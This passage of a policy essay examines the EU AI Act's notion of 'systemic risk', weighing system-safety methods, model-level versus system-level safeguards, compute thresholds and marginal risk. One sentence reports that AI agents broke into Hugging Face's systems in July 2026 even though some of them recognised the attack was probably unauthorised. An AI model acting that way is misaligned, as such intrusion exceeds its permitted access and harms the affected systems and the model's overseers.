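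*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the methods engineers use to find such dangers. One, failure mode and effects analysis, lists the ways something can fail and scores each failure by its severity, its likelihood and how easily someone could detect it. If the hospital applied this method only to the model, the result might be reassuring, because the model rarely miscalculates.

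System theoretic process analysis starts from a loss that people want to prevent, such as the poisoning of a patient. Analysts map who or what controls each step and what feedback that controller gets. They then look for unsafe actions and work out how each could happen. One unsafe action would be approving a dose without seeing the unit of weight, which the hospital could prevent by changing the screen. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning in industry. They concluded that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

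*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on Leveson to argue that highly reliable components are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face recognition program can be dangerous because it is accurate, if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Flying can be safe even with an imperfect weather forecast, because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

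A component's good record in one setting may also be weak evidence that it is safe in another. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) makes the same point with a humanoid robot, which poses different risks in a care home than in a factory.

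The setting in which a model is used can even undo a property that engineers built into it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of a crime prediction program that passes fairness tests. If biased policing still leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police already watch too closely, those arrests become training data for the next version.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply similar reasoning to misuse. A fraudulent email written by a model may read like an ordinary one, asking an employee to open a link before a deadline. The danger is in the linked web page, which is not in the model's input. A model could reliably avoid helping with such fraud only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in programs that scan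 emails and block known fraudulent sites.

They allow some exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safety measures sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in its surroundings, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. The argument about missing context has also become weaker for agents that carry out a whole task, because they can have context that a fraudster can hide from a model that only writes an email. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems themselves, and some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised.

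The Act uses the classification mainly to decide who must investigate, and the provider of a classified model then has to consider misuse and the conditions in which people will use the model. The system-safety argument would defeat the classification if the Act used it to judge whether a model is safe, but it has less force against this narrower use. *Unsafe at any AUC* accepts that tests of components are necessary, although they do not establish safety by themselves.

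An investigator can also rule out some dangers by finding that a model lacks a capability, although having the capability does not show how large the danger is. A model that cannot write working code will not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, however badly a hospital protects its computers. But this is true only of dangers that come from skill. Hallucinations come from a lack of it, so a definition that ties risk to high capabilities is likely to miss them.

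### The case for regulating the model

The Commission can identify, question and fine a model's provider. But after the overdose in the example, the hospital, the doctor and the makers of both programs could each blame the others. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy" once people accept that no technical fix will prevent it. The duties in Article 55 let regulators act without first settling who should pay for every harm.

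*Unsafe at any AUC* also contains evidence for putting duties on providers, although it mainly argues for governing the whole system. It describes how organisations push responsibility down to people with little control. If a medical chatbot recommends medicines a patient should not take, the nurse who failed to notice may be blamed. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's system had also failed. Dobbe's 2025 paper likewise argues that people who develop or deploy AI should prevent the malfunctions they can foresee, instead of expecting ordinary users to spot them.

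Another advantage of relying on capabilities is that companies can test them before release, and can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. Early assessment matters most for irreversible harm, which is one of the criteria that Hacker and colleagues themselves propose. Despite their doubts about model-level safety, Narayanan and Kapoor also want tests of the best models to provide early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. But as Dobbe points out, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found that such assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. A dangerous result is therefore good grounds for action, and is more reliable than a result that shows no danger.

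A provider can also fix many products at once. If a thousand companies each build a product on one model, and each has a 90 percent chance of adding a good filter, about a hundred products will remain unprotected. A fix in the model could protect all thousand. This argument is strongest for problems that are the same in every product, such as a model explaining how to make a nerve agent. It is weaker for the fraudulent emails. It is also weaker for models that companies have downloaded, because the provider cannot update those copies.

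The Act's legal certainty comes from its compute threshold, not from the idea of capability. A company can calculate whether it will exceed 10^25 operations, whereas a definition that depends on matching "the most advanced" models has no clear boundary. A high threshold also lets the Commission concentrate on a few companies, as the Code's chairs assumed it would.

Defenders can also point out that the Act's rules on systemic risk need not deal with every harm, because other rules cover particular uses. The DSA covers platforms, and the Act has separate risk management rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. But Hacker and colleagues note that many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, so hallucinations in a chatbot outside a very large platform may fall under no targeted rules.

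All but the last of these arguments are about who should act and when. They support choosing a small group of providers by a measure that is available early, an approach Hacker and colleagues accept. They don't justify counting a risk as systemic only if it is specific to advanced capabilities.

There is also an argument for that condition based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already poses. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk when companies decide how openly to release a model, and the level reading of Article 3(65) involves a similar comparison. If a criminal can get the same help from an older model that anyone can download, restricting the new one achieves little, because the criminal will use the older one instead.

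This argument works well for misuse, but it does not extend to harms that a model does to people who never chose it. If a leading model wrongly rejects a job applicant, she is harmed even if an older model would have rejected her too. Fixing the leading model would help her, because that is the model the employer uses. The capability condition therefore makes sense for cyberattacks and weapons, but much less sense for discrimination or false information.

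### What would a new name change?

Suppose lawmakers replaced "systemic risk" with "frontier-model risk" throughout the Act and changed nothing else. Some objections would disappear, while others would be as strong as before:

| Objection | What it hits | After the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| The term has an established meaning in finance | The word | Disappears |
| Less advanced models can also harm a whole society | The word and the rule | Nobody would read the Act as denying it, but those models might still escape the duties |
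| A model can leave the frontier without becoming safer | The rule | Remains |
| The harm must affect the Union market | The rule | Remains |
| Compute is an imperfect measure of capability | The rule | Remains |
| Safety depends on the whole system | The word, and any reliance on model tests alone | The name would no longer suggest that the Act covers the whole system, but the limits of model tests would remain |

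The new name would describe most of the category more accurately. But if the Commission designated an older model because half of Europe used it, it would have to say that the model posed a frontier-model risk. Separating the definition from the scope would avoid this, because the Commission could say that the model poses a systemic risk and that its reach justifies the extra duties.

Separation is therefore the better of the two reforms, provided lawmakers also decide which risks each provider must assess. They could keep the comparison with older models for misuse, where attackers can switch to those models, and drop it for harms such as discrimination. They could also keep the compute threshold as a rough way to choose which providers to supervise first.

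Neither reform would help with the three banks whose models all sell the same bonds. Article 55 applies to each provider and its models separately, so each provider could meet its duties under any definition of systemic risk. In finance, the European Systemic Risk Board watches for this kind of problem. For AI, someone would have to compare models from different providers to find shared weaknesses.
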